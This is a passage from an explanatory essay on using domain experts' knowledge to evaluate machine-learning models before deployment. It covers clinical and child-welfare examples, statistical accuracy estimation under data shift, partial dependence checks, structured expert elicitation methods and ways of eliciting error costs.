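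In child welfare, both kinds of error can do serious harm. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. If they turn away a real case, the child goes on suffering and may die. If they investigate a family where there is no abuse, they may cause the parents and children long-term distress and harm the parents' finances and careers. US agencies received 4.3 million reports in 2018, investigated 56% of them, and found abuse or neglect in only 16.8% of those cases, so about two million investigations found none.

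The county's model gives each case a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. The staff know when this score matters. If a child seems to be in immediate danger, a supervisor sends the case straight to investigation. A team usually discusses each of the other cases for five to ten minutes the next day, with the score in front of them. A low score for a child in obvious danger should therefore do little harm, because the supervisor has already acted, but it would count as a full error in a test that covers every report.

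Developers say that they need this sort of knowledge. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, health care and transport. One was a physician who worked on a model that predicts deaths. Besides high accuracy, the physician's team wanted to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as an error that leaves a critically ill patient in intensive care untreated. A standard table of errors would count that patient the same as any other missed case. Hong and colleagues conclude that domain expertise plays a large part in deciding which errors are catastrophic.

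The developers also asked domain experts to help write test cases with known correct behaviour. After deployment, it was sometimes less clear who should notice a problem. One data engineer at a bank described taking on some of the data scientist's worry about errors caused by changes in the incoming data. Since 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, the interviews are better evidence that developers want experts' help than that experts reliably spot catastrophic errors.

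How well a general-purpose language model performs depends heavily on what users type. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but did worse than a Google search when volunteers used them, because of how the volunteers phrased their questions. In a study discussed by BMJ (2026), only 43% of the advice on what to do next was correct, and the chatbots tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were. Newer chatbots may do better, but a family doctor, who hears incomplete and rambling accounts every day, would still know to include such accounts in the test.

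### Whether statistics could replace the expert

Once a model is running, the hospital has records of the actual cases but may not know their outcomes for months. If it could estimate the model's accuracy from these unlabelled cases (inputs without the right answers), it might not need to ask anyone how the new patients differ.

The simplest methods use the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its prediction for each of 100 patients. If past predictions made with that much confidence were right 90% of the time, we can expect about 90 correct predictions. Averaging the confidence over all the new cases gives an estimate of accuracy without knowing their outcomes.

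Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this idea into a test of whether accuracy has dropped too far. It has three steps:

1. Take labelled examples from the original source that played no part in training or testing the model. Use them to fit a formula that predicts whether the model's answer is right: p_c(x) = σ(w · s(x) + b). Here s(x) is a list of signals such as the model's confidence, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability.
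2. Calculate p_c for every case in the ordinary test set and for every new, unlabelled case, and average each group.
3. Start from the assumption that accuracy on the new cases is lower by more than a chosen margin m. If the averages provide strong enough evidence against this, declare the model suitable. Otherwise, declare the result inconclusive.

Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 experiments with satellite images, online comments and images of cells. On the satellite images, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%.

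The filter works only if p_c is as reliable on the new cases as on the old ones. Pouget and colleagues state that this is impossible without specific assumptions about how the two sources differ, citing a 2010 result by David and colleagues. They mention Garg and colleagues (2022) among the many researchers who have estimated accuracy from confidence or related signals, and the same difficulty applies to any such method.

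Suppose, for example, that 100 patients on the new ward have mild pain and a normal heart rate. The model marks all of them as not urgent with 98% confidence, because only 2% of such patients on the old wards were urgent. But the new ward treats people with heart disease, and many of them take beta blockers, which slow the heart, so a normal heart rate is less reassuring. Perhaps 30 of the 100 are urgent.

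If the model's inputs don't include medication, the data, the model's answers and its confidence are the same whether two or thirty of these patients are urgent. Any method that uses only this information must give the same estimate in both situations, so it will be badly wrong in at least one. More unlabelled patients would make the estimate more precise but no more likely to be right.

A cardiac nurse could explain what the drugs do, and the hospital would then know to collect some outcomes before trusting the estimate. If the new ward only took overflow patients from the old ones, the nurse could tell the hospital that instead, and the estimate would probably be sound.

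Pouget and colleagues describe a favourable case in which every group in the new population was already part of the old one, even if it was small. Developers can then check that p_c is accurate within each group, a technique called multicalibration. In lending, one such group might be people with short credit histories. A loan officer may know whether a new branch will serve more of these people or customers unlike any the bank has had before. If nobody can offer such an assumption about the new population, Pouget and colleagues rely on continuing quality checks and an adjusted margin.

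With the right assumption, a statistical method should measure accuracy much better than a nurse could by guessing, but someone else still has to estimate the harm. At the hypothetical hospital's cost ratio of 20, a drop in accuracy of two percentage points could mean 20 more false alarms per 1,000 patients, at a cost of 20 units, or 20 more missed cases, at a cost of 400. Like Ulichney and Coston's reweighting, the filter is no use for a ward that hasn't opened yet.

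### Checking a model's curves

Experts can also look for hazards in a finished model. A common tool is a curve that shows how the average prediction changes with one input. To draw it for tumour stage, set every test patient's stage to the lowest value, keep their other features as they are, and average the model's predictions. Then repeat this for each higher stage. For a model f and n patients, the height of the curve for feature j at value v is:

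PD_j(v) = (1/n) · Σ_i f(x_i with feature j set to v)

Statisticians call this a partial dependence plot. Someone who has never trained a model can read it and judge whether survival should rise from one stage to the next.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used such curves to compare a model with clinicians' experience. The data covered 85,432 US men diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiation. The model, built with XGBoost, combined the results of many small decision trees to predict from 23 features whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment.

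Some of the curves made little clinical sense, even with 68,345 patients in the training data. Predicted survival did not fall steadily as the tumour stage rose. Nor did it fall steadily with rising PSA, a protein measured in the blood, or with one of the two grades that describe how abnormal the cancer cells look. Some of the odd stretches were in ranges with plenty of patients, so a shortage of data can't explain them all.

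The researchers surveyed five clinicians about how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They picked out the features on which most of the clinicians agreed that the effect always goes in one direction, then discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. This produced nine constraints. Predicted survival could never rise with:

- age
- other illnesses
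- PSA
- either of the two cell grades
- any of four measures of stage

They then trained a second model that had to obey all nine.

Both models had an AUROC of 0.77, so the test data gave no reason to prefer the one with sensible curves. Vallon and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on smaller samples, drawing 300 at random for each size. The constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 patients and made no noticeable difference with more. This is what D'Amour and colleagues expected when many models are tied on the test.

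Vallon and colleagues tested whether the model was so flexible that any nine constraints would have been harmless. They reversed the constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or stage. Performance was significantly worse at every sample size, so the clinicians' answers were informative, though knowing that older patients die sooner does not require years of practice. The study did not test whether the constrained model would do better in another hospital.

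Vallon and colleagues then tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its predictions for individual patients. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two bar charts, one from each model, showing the five most important features and how much each raised or lowered predicted survival. They had to choose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed.

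They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance, and their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5. They chose it more often when the two models' explanations differed more. The average difference was around 5, and each extra unit multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 1.34.

Vallon and colleagues see this as early evidence that clinicians' preferences could help to train such models. A more cautious reading is that the charts were a poor way to ask for those preferences. A chart for one patient shows how much the PSA level affected that patient's prediction, but not what the model would predict if the level were higher, so clinicians could hardly see that the unconstrained model breaks the rule. The experiment was also small, and each patient's case went to only one clinician. Still, a hospital with an hour of a specialist's time would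 probably do better by asking for rules or showing whole curves than by going through individual predictions.

### Searching for the largest disagreement

A model with hundreds of features has too many curves for anyone to study. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) propose a search that picks out the cases that deserve an expert's attention. It compares the new model f with a reference model f₀ that people already trust, and looks for the case x on which they differ most:

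maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D measures the difference between two predictions, such as the gap between two probabilities. C, the certification set, should contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely. Wei and colleagues give the example of a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The search therefore covers cases missing from the test data.

The reference model might be a scoring system that doctors have used for decades, a small decision tree that engineers have checked against what they know of a manufacturing process, or another model that has been in use for a long time without trouble. If both models are decision trees, the search for the largest difference between their predictions is simple. Each tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one prediction per region, so a computer only has to compare the regions that overlap.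 For a model that adds up one curve per feature, the computer can find the extremes of each curve separately. A large neural network has no such structure, so the search may miss the largest difference.

Wei and colleagues tried this on US mortgage data. They imagined a lender whose experts trust a decision tree but want to replace it with a more accurate additive model. The new model's estimates of the chance of a loan were furthest above the tree's for applicants who had asked for preapproval and whose debts were more than 52% of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance, but the new model gave the preapproval request a lot of weight. An expert might well agree with the tree's estimate.

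The largest gaps in the other direction pointed to a weakness in the tree. It gave everyone in one broad group a 65% chance of approval, while the new model gave a much lower chance to members of that group with low incomes, high debts and loans as large as the value of the house. An expert might prefer the new model here. In another dataset, on income, the search led Wei and colleagues to a strange dip in the curve for investment losses, between about $1,600 and $1,760, which they suspect is an artefact.

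The experts in these examples are hypothetical, so the study shows that the search finds cases worth discussing, but not how experts would judge them. Wei and colleagues also warn against choosing the model with the smallest deviation, since a model may differ from the reference because it is better. The search also ignores how common a case is. A gap of 60 percentage points for one patient in a million may matter less than a gap of 10 points for a fifth of patients, and someone who knows the ward would have to say which cases are rare and which are common.

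### Hazards that inspection misses

The curves are averages, so they can hide problems. If a feature raises the predicted risk for men and lowers it by the same amount for women, its curve may be nearly flat. Changing one feature at a time can also create impossible patients. In the prostate data, for example, the overall stage depends on the size and spread of the tumour. Setting everyone's overall stage to the highest value while leaving small tumours unchanged produces patients no clinician has seen, so clinicians have little basis for judging the prediction.

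All this assumes that an expert can interpret the model's inputs. Neural networks that read images or text don't have a separate input for each symptom. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on the inner workings of such networks has had too little practical effect. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a map of influential pixels doesn't show that. Most of the methods also need access to the network's internal settings, which many companies keep private, so a hospital that rents a language model from such a company usually can't inspect it this way.

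Other hazards can't appear in any curve because they aren't among the model's inputs. An expert could study every curve of the model for the new cardiac ward without learning that its patients take beta blockers, since the model has no input for medication. The maximum-deviation search also misses these hazards because it varies only the model's existing inputs. It can test a body temperature of 27°C, but not what happens when nurses mute the alerts or a clinic's internet connection fails.

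Experts can find these hazards only by thinking about the place where the model will run, and they may need prompting to mention them. The nurses in Thailand worked in poor light every day and had no reason to bring it up until someone told them that the system would reject dark photographs.

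## How experts' knowledge is turned into numbers

The nurses in the Thai clinics knew that they worked in poor light. Before this knowledge can affect the choice of a model, someone has to turn it into numbers: the share of photographs that will be too dark, how often the model fails on them, and how much harm each failure does. Analysts divide the model's use into scenarios, measure what they can, and ask experts to estimate the rest. The experts' estimates depend heavily on how the analysts ask for them.

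### Splitting the risk into scenarios

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, took their definition of risk from statistical decision theory, where it means the expected loss from a way of making decisions. They worked at the company Neurocat and at Volkswagen, and their main example is the camera system of a self-driving car. Its input depends on the scene x in front of the car and on any disturbance δ, such as rain, fog or deliberate tampering with a street sign. For a model f, the risk is:

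ρ = the average of L(f(x + δ)) over all scenes and disturbances, weighted by their probabilities

L is the loss from the decision based on the model's output. The number of wrongly labelled pixels would be a poor choice for L, because missing a pedestrian is worse on ground the model has marked as drivable than on ground it has marked as off limits.

The calculation has four steps:

1. List the kinds of case and the kinds of disturbance. Each combination is a scenario.
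2. For each scenario i, run the model on many sampled cases and average the loss. Schwerdtner and colleagues call this average, ρ_i, a key risk indicator.
3. Give each scenario a weight α_i equal to its probability, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Add up the weighted indicators: ρ = Σ α_i · ρ_i

This is the formula for deployment risk with the error rates and costs of each scenario already multiplied together. Model A's key risk indicators are 250 for patients like the test data and 1,300 for the new ward, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the total of 460 per 1,000 patients. The separate indicators also show that the model needs work on the new ward. Schwerdtner and colleagues also store the loss for every sampled case, so if an expert later revises a weight, the analyst can recalculate the total without rerunning the model.

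Choosing the weights is harder when scenarios combine. Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients are on the new ward, and blood results reach the model late for 10% of patients across the hospital but for 30% on the new ward, which is a long way from the laboratory. Then 6% of patients are on the new ward and have late results, whereas multiplying 20% by the hospital-wide 10% would give only 2%. The analyst therefore has to ask how often results will be late on the new ward, instead of using the figure for the whole hospital.

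Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 image classifiers. They changed the brightness and contrast of the test images, rotated them, and added shadows, random noise, artificial rain and fog. They also altered some images specifically to fool the classifiers. No expert set the losses or weights. Every change in a classifier's answer had a loss of 1, and the final score was the unweighted average of the indicators.

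The unweighted average could easily mislead a buyer. One training method made the classifiers much more robust to deliberate attacks but hardly changed their robustness to anything else. In the self-driving example, Schwerdtner and colleagues suppose a 0.1% chance of an attack on a street sign. With that weight, the method would lose nearly all of its advantage in the total. The case study shows that the calculation is practical, but the ranking of the 20 classifiers depends on probabilities that nobody estimated.

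The method relies on assumptions that software can't check: that the list of scenarios is complete, that the sampled cases are typical of their scenarios, and that the weights and losses are right.

### What to measure and what to ask

| Part of the formula | Measure, if possible | Otherwise, ask experts for |
|---|---|---|
| p, the share of each kind of case | Admission and referral records | A range and a best guess |
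| q, how often the model makes each mistake | A stress test on labelled cases | The conditions that will change, to compute a worst case |
| c, the loss from each mistake | Accounts, for the financial part only | A decision threshold, or choices between error tables |

Error rates are usually the best quantities to measure. Suppose the hospital can borrow 500 labelled records from a similar ward elsewhere, and Model A misses an urgent case in 30 of them. The estimated rate is then 6%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. A nurse who has never seen the model run has no comparable evidence on which to base an estimate. If nobody has such records, the hospital can test the model on altered versions of its own, as D'Amour and colleagues did when they shifted the times of blood tests. In such a stress test, the expert says which alterations are realistic.

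For the shares and the costs, the obvious approach is to ask someone for a number. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, report that experimental psychologists have found this doesn't produce accurate probabilities. They list four common biases, all of which could affect a head nurse's estimate of the new ward's share of patients:

- **Motivational:** the nurse wants more staff for the ward, so a high share is convenient.
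- **Cognitive:** the nurse works out the share from several figures that don't fit together.
- **Anchoring:** the nurse starts from an earlier estimate and adjusts it.
- **Availability:** the nurse remembers one chaotic week and gives it too much weight.

Bedford and colleagues also distinguish three roles: a decision-maker who owns the problem, experts who give the estimates, and an analyst who chooses the experts, writes the questions and works out how to combine the answers. Separating the roles makes it easier for outsiders to see where a number came from, but it costs money, so a small clinic may need one person to fill two of them.

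### The IDEA protocol

Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning a person's knowledge into probabilities, quantities or preferences. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe a version cheap enough to run by email and spreadsheet. The letters stand for its steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the questions, clears up what they mean and answers them alone.
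2. **Discuss.** The experts see everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator asks them to explain their reasons, and what could make the true value unusually high or low.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again, privately.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second set of answers, normally by taking the average.

The questions have to be precise. "What share of patients will come from the new ward?" could refer to admissions or to days in bed, and to the first month or the first year. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking about frequencies, because people misunderstand them less often than percentages. For a quantity like this one, they use a question in four parts, which the hospital could word as follows:

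1. Of the 1,000 patients that the model scores after the ward opens, what is the lowest number who could plausibly be on the new ward?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number will be between your lowest and highest?

Experts give their best guess third so that they think about reasons for extreme values before they settle on a number. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as 0 and 1,000. Confidence below 50% would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, which people rarely believe about a range they have just given.

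Experts will choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst rescales their ranges to a common level before anyone compares them. With a best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and common level S:

- new lower limit = B − (B − L) · S / C
- new upper limit = B + (U − B) · S / C

Suppose the nurse gives a lowest value of 100, a highest value of 400 and a best guess of 200, with 60% confidence. At a common level of 80%, the range becomes 67 to 467. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that experts are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level and the analyst rescales the range, though asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler. Rescaling adds some error, since the formula stretches every range in the same way whatever the expert had in mind. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, which tests experts' ranges against the true values, describes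 rescaling as adding noise to data that are already noisy.

The discussion can matter more than the averaging. In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at a site on the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the remaining guess was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. The facilitator doesn't push for agreement, and an expert with a good reason for an unusual answer should keep it.

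Suppose three experts at the hypothetical hospital end the second round with best guesses of 10%, 20% and 30%. Their average is 20%, which is the share used for Models A and B.

That average may not suit the formula for deployment risk, which uses the expected share (the mean of the values the expert thinks possible). The IDEA protocol does not specify whether a best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value. The nurse answered 100, 200 and 400, so the high answer is further from the best guess than the low one. If 100 and 400 are absolute limits, and probability rises in a straight line from 100 to 200 and falls in a straight line from 200 to 400, the mean is about 233, or 23% of patients. An analyst who needs a mean should tell the experts so before they answer.

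Statisticians also disagree about how to combine the ranges. Hemming and colleagues average the experts' lower limits and, separately, their upper limits, because this method is quick and everyone can follow it. They acknowledge that in recent tests on 73 earlier elicitations, it did worse than fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions.

For a single event, such as whether the ward will open by March, the expert gives only a lowest, highest and best-guess probability. The question about confidence is dropped because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

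Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 20 participants for the protocol, although having more than 6 to 12 adds little. They also suggest asking at most 15 to 20 questions in a day. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the rounds take two to six weeks. A hospital may not have ten people who know a ward that hasn't opened, and might have to recruit staff from similar wards elsewhere.

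Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that experts' pooled estimates almost always outperformed individual ones, though they don't claim that the IDEA protocol guarantees accuracy. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the same protocol in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate how much language models add to the damage from cyberattacks.

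### Weighting experts by their record

A plain average treats all three experts at the hospital as equally good. Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, gives more weight to those who do well on a test (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). Along with the real questions, experts answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts aren't expected to know these answers exactly, but should be able to give a sensible range.

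For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values, which the truth should fall below with probability 5%, 50% and 95%. On 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average see:

- 1 true answer below the lowest value
- 9 between the lowest and the middle value
- 9 between the middle and the highest value
- 1 above the highest value

If five true answers fall below an expert's ranges and five fall above them, the ranges are far too narrow. The calibration score reflects how well the actual counts match the expected ones. Experts could avoid such misses by giving very wide ranges, so they also get an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges. The analyst combines the two scores into a weight for each expert.

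Suppose the experts who said 10%, 20% and 30% earn weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pooled share is then:

0.5 · 10% + 0.3 · 20% + 0.2 · 30% = 17%

The expert with the lowest estimate did best on the test, so the pooled share falls from 20% to 17%. Model B has the lower expected cost at either figure.

The method works only if people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real ones. The best seed questions are on the same subject as the real ones and have answers that become known shortly after the elicitation. For the new ward, the analyst could ask about next month's admissions to the existing wards. As a last resort, the analyst can use questions on a related subject whose answers are already on record. The analyst must keep the answers to the seed questions out of any briefing documents.

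Seed questions should have the same form as the real ones, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

Small whole numbers cause a different problem. Suppose an expert thinks that one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased and gives 1 as the middle value. The only smaller count is 0, but giving 0 as the lowest value implies a one-in-twenty chance that the number of diseased reefs will be negative. A nurse would face the same problem if asked how many of the first ten patients on the new ward will be urgent.

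Analysts can mix the two methods. *Assessing the probability of introduction and spread of avian influenza (AI) virus* describes a survey in which experts answered the four-part question for 29 probabilities about bird flu on commercial poultry farms in Australia. The researchers also asked five test questions so that they could weight the experts' opinions, although five is a small number for distinguishing skill from luck.

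According to Hanea and Nane, equal weights often give as good a central estimate as unequal weights, but unequal weights describe the uncertainty better. A hospital that needs only a best estimate of the share could therefore reasonably skip the test.

### Probabilities inferred from decisions

An analyst can also estimate experts' uncertainty from the decisions they make in their normal work, instead of asking them for probabilities. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* because direct questions require some knowledge of statistics, and a number in the question can influence the answer. They don't ask experts to bet on hypothetical events either. This would avoid the statistics, but people may not think hard when nothing is at stake.

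In earlier work, Falconer and colleagues fitted a model to a parole board's decisions. The board refuses parole partly because a prisoner might commit another crime, so the researchers took the model's output as a measure of the board's uncertainty about reoffending. The newer study extends the idea to 3,152 images of colon tissue, each labelled with the majority diagnosis of seven pathologists. To get a range instead of a single probability, the analyst runs the same image through a neural network many times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and fits a distribution to the outputs. The analyst can check the results against the number of pathologists who agreed on each image, because the network's predictions should not be confident for images they disagreed on.

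The method makes a strong assumption that a decision reflects a probability. A parole board that greatly fears a new crime may refuse parole to someone it considers unlikely to reoffend. Its decisions then depend on both the probability of a crime and how bad the board thinks the crime would be, and a model fitted to the decisions can't separate the two. The method also can't estimate the new ward's share of patients, because nobody has made decisions there yet.

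### Costs from a decision threshold

The IDEA protocol and Cooke's method are for estimating facts. Deciding how much worse a missed urgent case is than a false alarm is a value judgement, and most people find it hard to express as a number. A doctor may find it easier to say how likely an urgent illness would have to be before they would examine the patient.

This probability is the doctor's threshold, t, and it gives a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t. The formula reverses the earlier calculation, in which the hospital's cost ratio of 20 gave an alert threshold of 1/21, or about 5%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Pauker and Kassirer with bringing error costs into clinical decision-making.

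At low probabilities, slight rounding changes the ratio a lot. An answer of 5% gives a ratio of 19, 4% gives 24, and 2% gives 49. It may help to ask how many patients the doctor would be willing to examine to find one urgent case, where an answer of 21 gives a ratio of 20.

Vickers and Elkin's net benefit formula uses the threshold directly to score a model:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) · t / (1 − t)

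TP is the number of urgent cases that the model flags, FP is the number of false alarms, and n is the number of patients. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 patients on the existing wards are urgent. Model A misses 10 of them and raises 50 false alarms, so at t = 1/21 its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.050/20 = 0.0375. Model B misses 15 and raises 65 false alarms, so its net benefit is about 0.0318. Flagging every patient would give a net benefit of 0.05 − 0.95/20 = 0.0025, and flagging nobody would give zero.

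Net benefit always ranks models on the same patients in the same order as their costs do. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and r is the cost ratio:

net benefit = (share of patients who are urgent) − (total cost) / (n · r)

For Model A, this gives 0.05 − 250/20,000 = 0.0375 again. Net benefit is practical because a doctor only has to supply a threshold. When doctors disagree, the analyst can plot net benefit across a range of thresholds and see whether the disagreement affects the ranking.

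The method assumes that all missed cases are equally bad and that all false alarms are equally bad. But the hundredth false alarm of a shift may do more harm than the first, because staff have begun to ignore the alerts. The method also assumes that the doctor's threshold reflects harm to patients. A doctor worried about lawsuits might give a lower threshold, and a doctor with no free beds might give a higher one.

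One threshold is enough only when there are two possible answers. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that the number of error penalties grows with the square of the number of classes. A model that chooses among ten diagnoses can make 90 kinds of error.

### Costs from pairs of error tables

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called metric elicitation. It finds how much worse an expert considers one kind of error than another, without asking the expert for a number. An analyst shows the expert two error tables, each counting one classifier's right and wrong answers, and asks which is preferable.

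For example, a doctor might compare these results for 1,000 patients:

| Comparison | First table | Second table | Doctor prefers | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 missed, 150 false alarms | 20 missed, 50 false alarms | First | Above 10 |
| 2 | 5 missed, 300 false alarms | 10 missed, 150 false alarms | Second | Below 30 |
| 3 | 8 missed, 190 false alarms | 10 missed, 150 false alarms | First | Above 20 |

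In the first comparison, the doctor accepts 100 more false alarms to avoid 10 missed cases, so the doctor must consider a missed case more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Three answers narrow this ratio to between 20 and 30.

Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the expert judges a table by a weighted sum of its right answers:

score = m₁ · (share of true positives) + m₀ · (share of true negatives)

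They prove that the classifier with the best score flags every case whose probability of being positive is at least m₀ / (m₁ + m₀). With weights of 20 and 1, that is 1/21 again. Each cost ratio therefore has its own best threshold, and the analyst can find the ratio by finding the threshold whose error table the expert likes best. An appendix to Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, sets out the search:

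1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Work out the error tables for thresholds at both ends of the interval and at the quarter, half and three-quarter points.
3. Ask the expert to compare each table with the next.
4. The score rises to a single peak and then falls, so the answers show which half of the interval contains the peak. This can be the lower, upper or middle half. Discard the rest.
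5. Repeat until the interval is short enough, then take its midpoint.

Each round halves the interval. Narrowing it to a length of 0.05 takes five rounds of four comparisons, or 20 in all. Hiranandani's thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), reduces this to at most three comparisons a round, or at most 15 in all.

The search requires a model that gives accurate probabilities for individual cases, and tables that some real classifier could produce. It also assumes that the expert cares only about the totals. A doctor who would object if most of the missed patients were children can't express this by choosing between tables. According to Hiranandani and colleagues' analysis, occasional inconsistent answers have a limited effect on the result.

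Ali and colleagues ran what they describe as the first practical test. Ten people, aged 25 to 28, compared error tables for a model that diagnoses breast cancer. Five said they had no knowledge of healthcare, two had some, and three didn't answer. None is described as a clinician, so the results may not apply to doctors.

The elicited weights differed widely. Six of the ten people weighted a missed cancer as six or seven times as bad as a false alarm, two as about twice as bad, and two as 31 times as bad. Everyone could say which error was worse, but nobody was fully confident about how much worse. They agreed that comparing tables was easier than naming a ratio.

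After the search, each participant compared 15 more random pairs of tables. The elicited weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, and more than 85% for nine of the ten. However, many random pairs are probably easy, so a rather different ratio might have predicted most of the same choices. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison.

The stopping rule is also too coarse for high cost ratios. After five rounds, the interval is 1/32 long. For the two people with a ratio of 31, it runs from about 0.016 to 0.047, which covers ratios from 20 to 63. For those with a ratio of 7, it covers only ratios from about 6 to 8. A hospital that thinks its ratio is near 20 should either run more rounds or start the search with a narrower range of low thresholds.

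Later work has widened what experts can compare. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds other costs and rewards of a classifier to its accuracy. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) applies such comparisons to classifiers that can give several possible answers when unsure. The user compares results on a hypothetical set of cases, and the choices show how much uncertainty the user will tolerate. A hospital could use a similar method to decide how often a model should leave a case to a doctor.

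### When an expert can name a change but not its size

A doctor may know that a new hospital orders fewer blood tests, but not how many fewer or for which patients. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) describes a way for an analyst to calculate how badly the model could perform under the change the doctor names, using only the existing test data.

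The user first divides the variables into groups. Z contains those whose distribution should stay fixed, such as age and medical history. W contains those that may change for a given Z, such as whether a doctor orders a test. Everything else, V, continues to depend on W and Z as before. The probability of a patient's data is then:

P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z)

Only the middle term may change. The user also chooses a proportion s, and the analyst looks for the part of the test data, of size s, on which the model has the highest average loss. This part must have the same distribution of Z as the full data:

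worst-case loss = max over h of (1/s) · E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)], with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s

μ(W, Z) is the average loss for patients with given values of W and Z, and h(W, Z) is the fraction of those patients included in the worst part.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are under 70, and half of the patients in each age group get the test. The model's costs per 1,000 patients of each kind are:

| | With the test | Without the test |
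|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 100 | 200 |
| 70 and over | 500 | 800 |

The average cost is 400. With s = 0.8, the worst part contains all the untested patients in each age group and some of the tested ones, and the cost rises to 425. With s = 0.5, it contains only untested patients, and the cost is 500. If the analyst also let age change, the worst half would contain only patients aged 70 and over, and the cost would be 650. That figure is for an older population, a change the doctor never mentioned. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same problem with a real diagnostic model. When they let all the features shift, the ages in the worst part differed greatly from those in the full data, but when they let only test ordering shift, the ages stayed the same.

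With one test and two age groups, the doctor could simply guess the new testing rate. The method is more useful when the decision to order a test depends on dozens of features and nobody can say which patients won't be tested. The analyst then has to use machine learning to estimate μ and the cut-off for the worst part. Subbaswamy and colleagues add a correction for errors in those estimates.

The user still has to choose s, which means judging how large the change could be. In the example, s = 0.8 assumes that the testing rate, now 50%, falls no lower than 37.5%. A doctor could probably say whether that is realistic but wouldn't know how to interpret "s = 0.8", so the analyst should translate s into a testing rate.

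A worst case can also be unrealistic if nothing limits how far conditions can change. In an example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the worst case without a limit is a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. The paper therefore limits how far testing rates can move, and a doctor can help set that limit.

The method can change how common the recorded situations are, but it can't create new ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that data from an emergency department can't show how a model will do in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in the emergency department. The method also estimates the worst case rather than the expected loss, so if the hospital uses the result as the key risk indicator for one scenario, the total will overstate the deployment risk unless the worst case occurs.

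## Why people without domain knowledge are a poor substitute

Getting estimates from experts can take months, and doctors and nurses have patients to see. A hospital could get answers much sooner from paid online workers or from its own data scientists. Some well-known experiments suggest that this can work, at least for choosing between two models.

### Crowd workers and two text classifiers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained two classifiers to tell whether a post in an online discussion group was about Christianity or atheism. One learned from the original posts. The other learned from a cleaned version, without many of the words that would be useless anywhere else. The researchers then tried both on 1,638 web pages, half about each subject:

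| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

To show people what a classifier relies on, Ribeiro and colleagues invented a method called LIME. It explains the prediction for one document in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the document, each with some words deleted at random.
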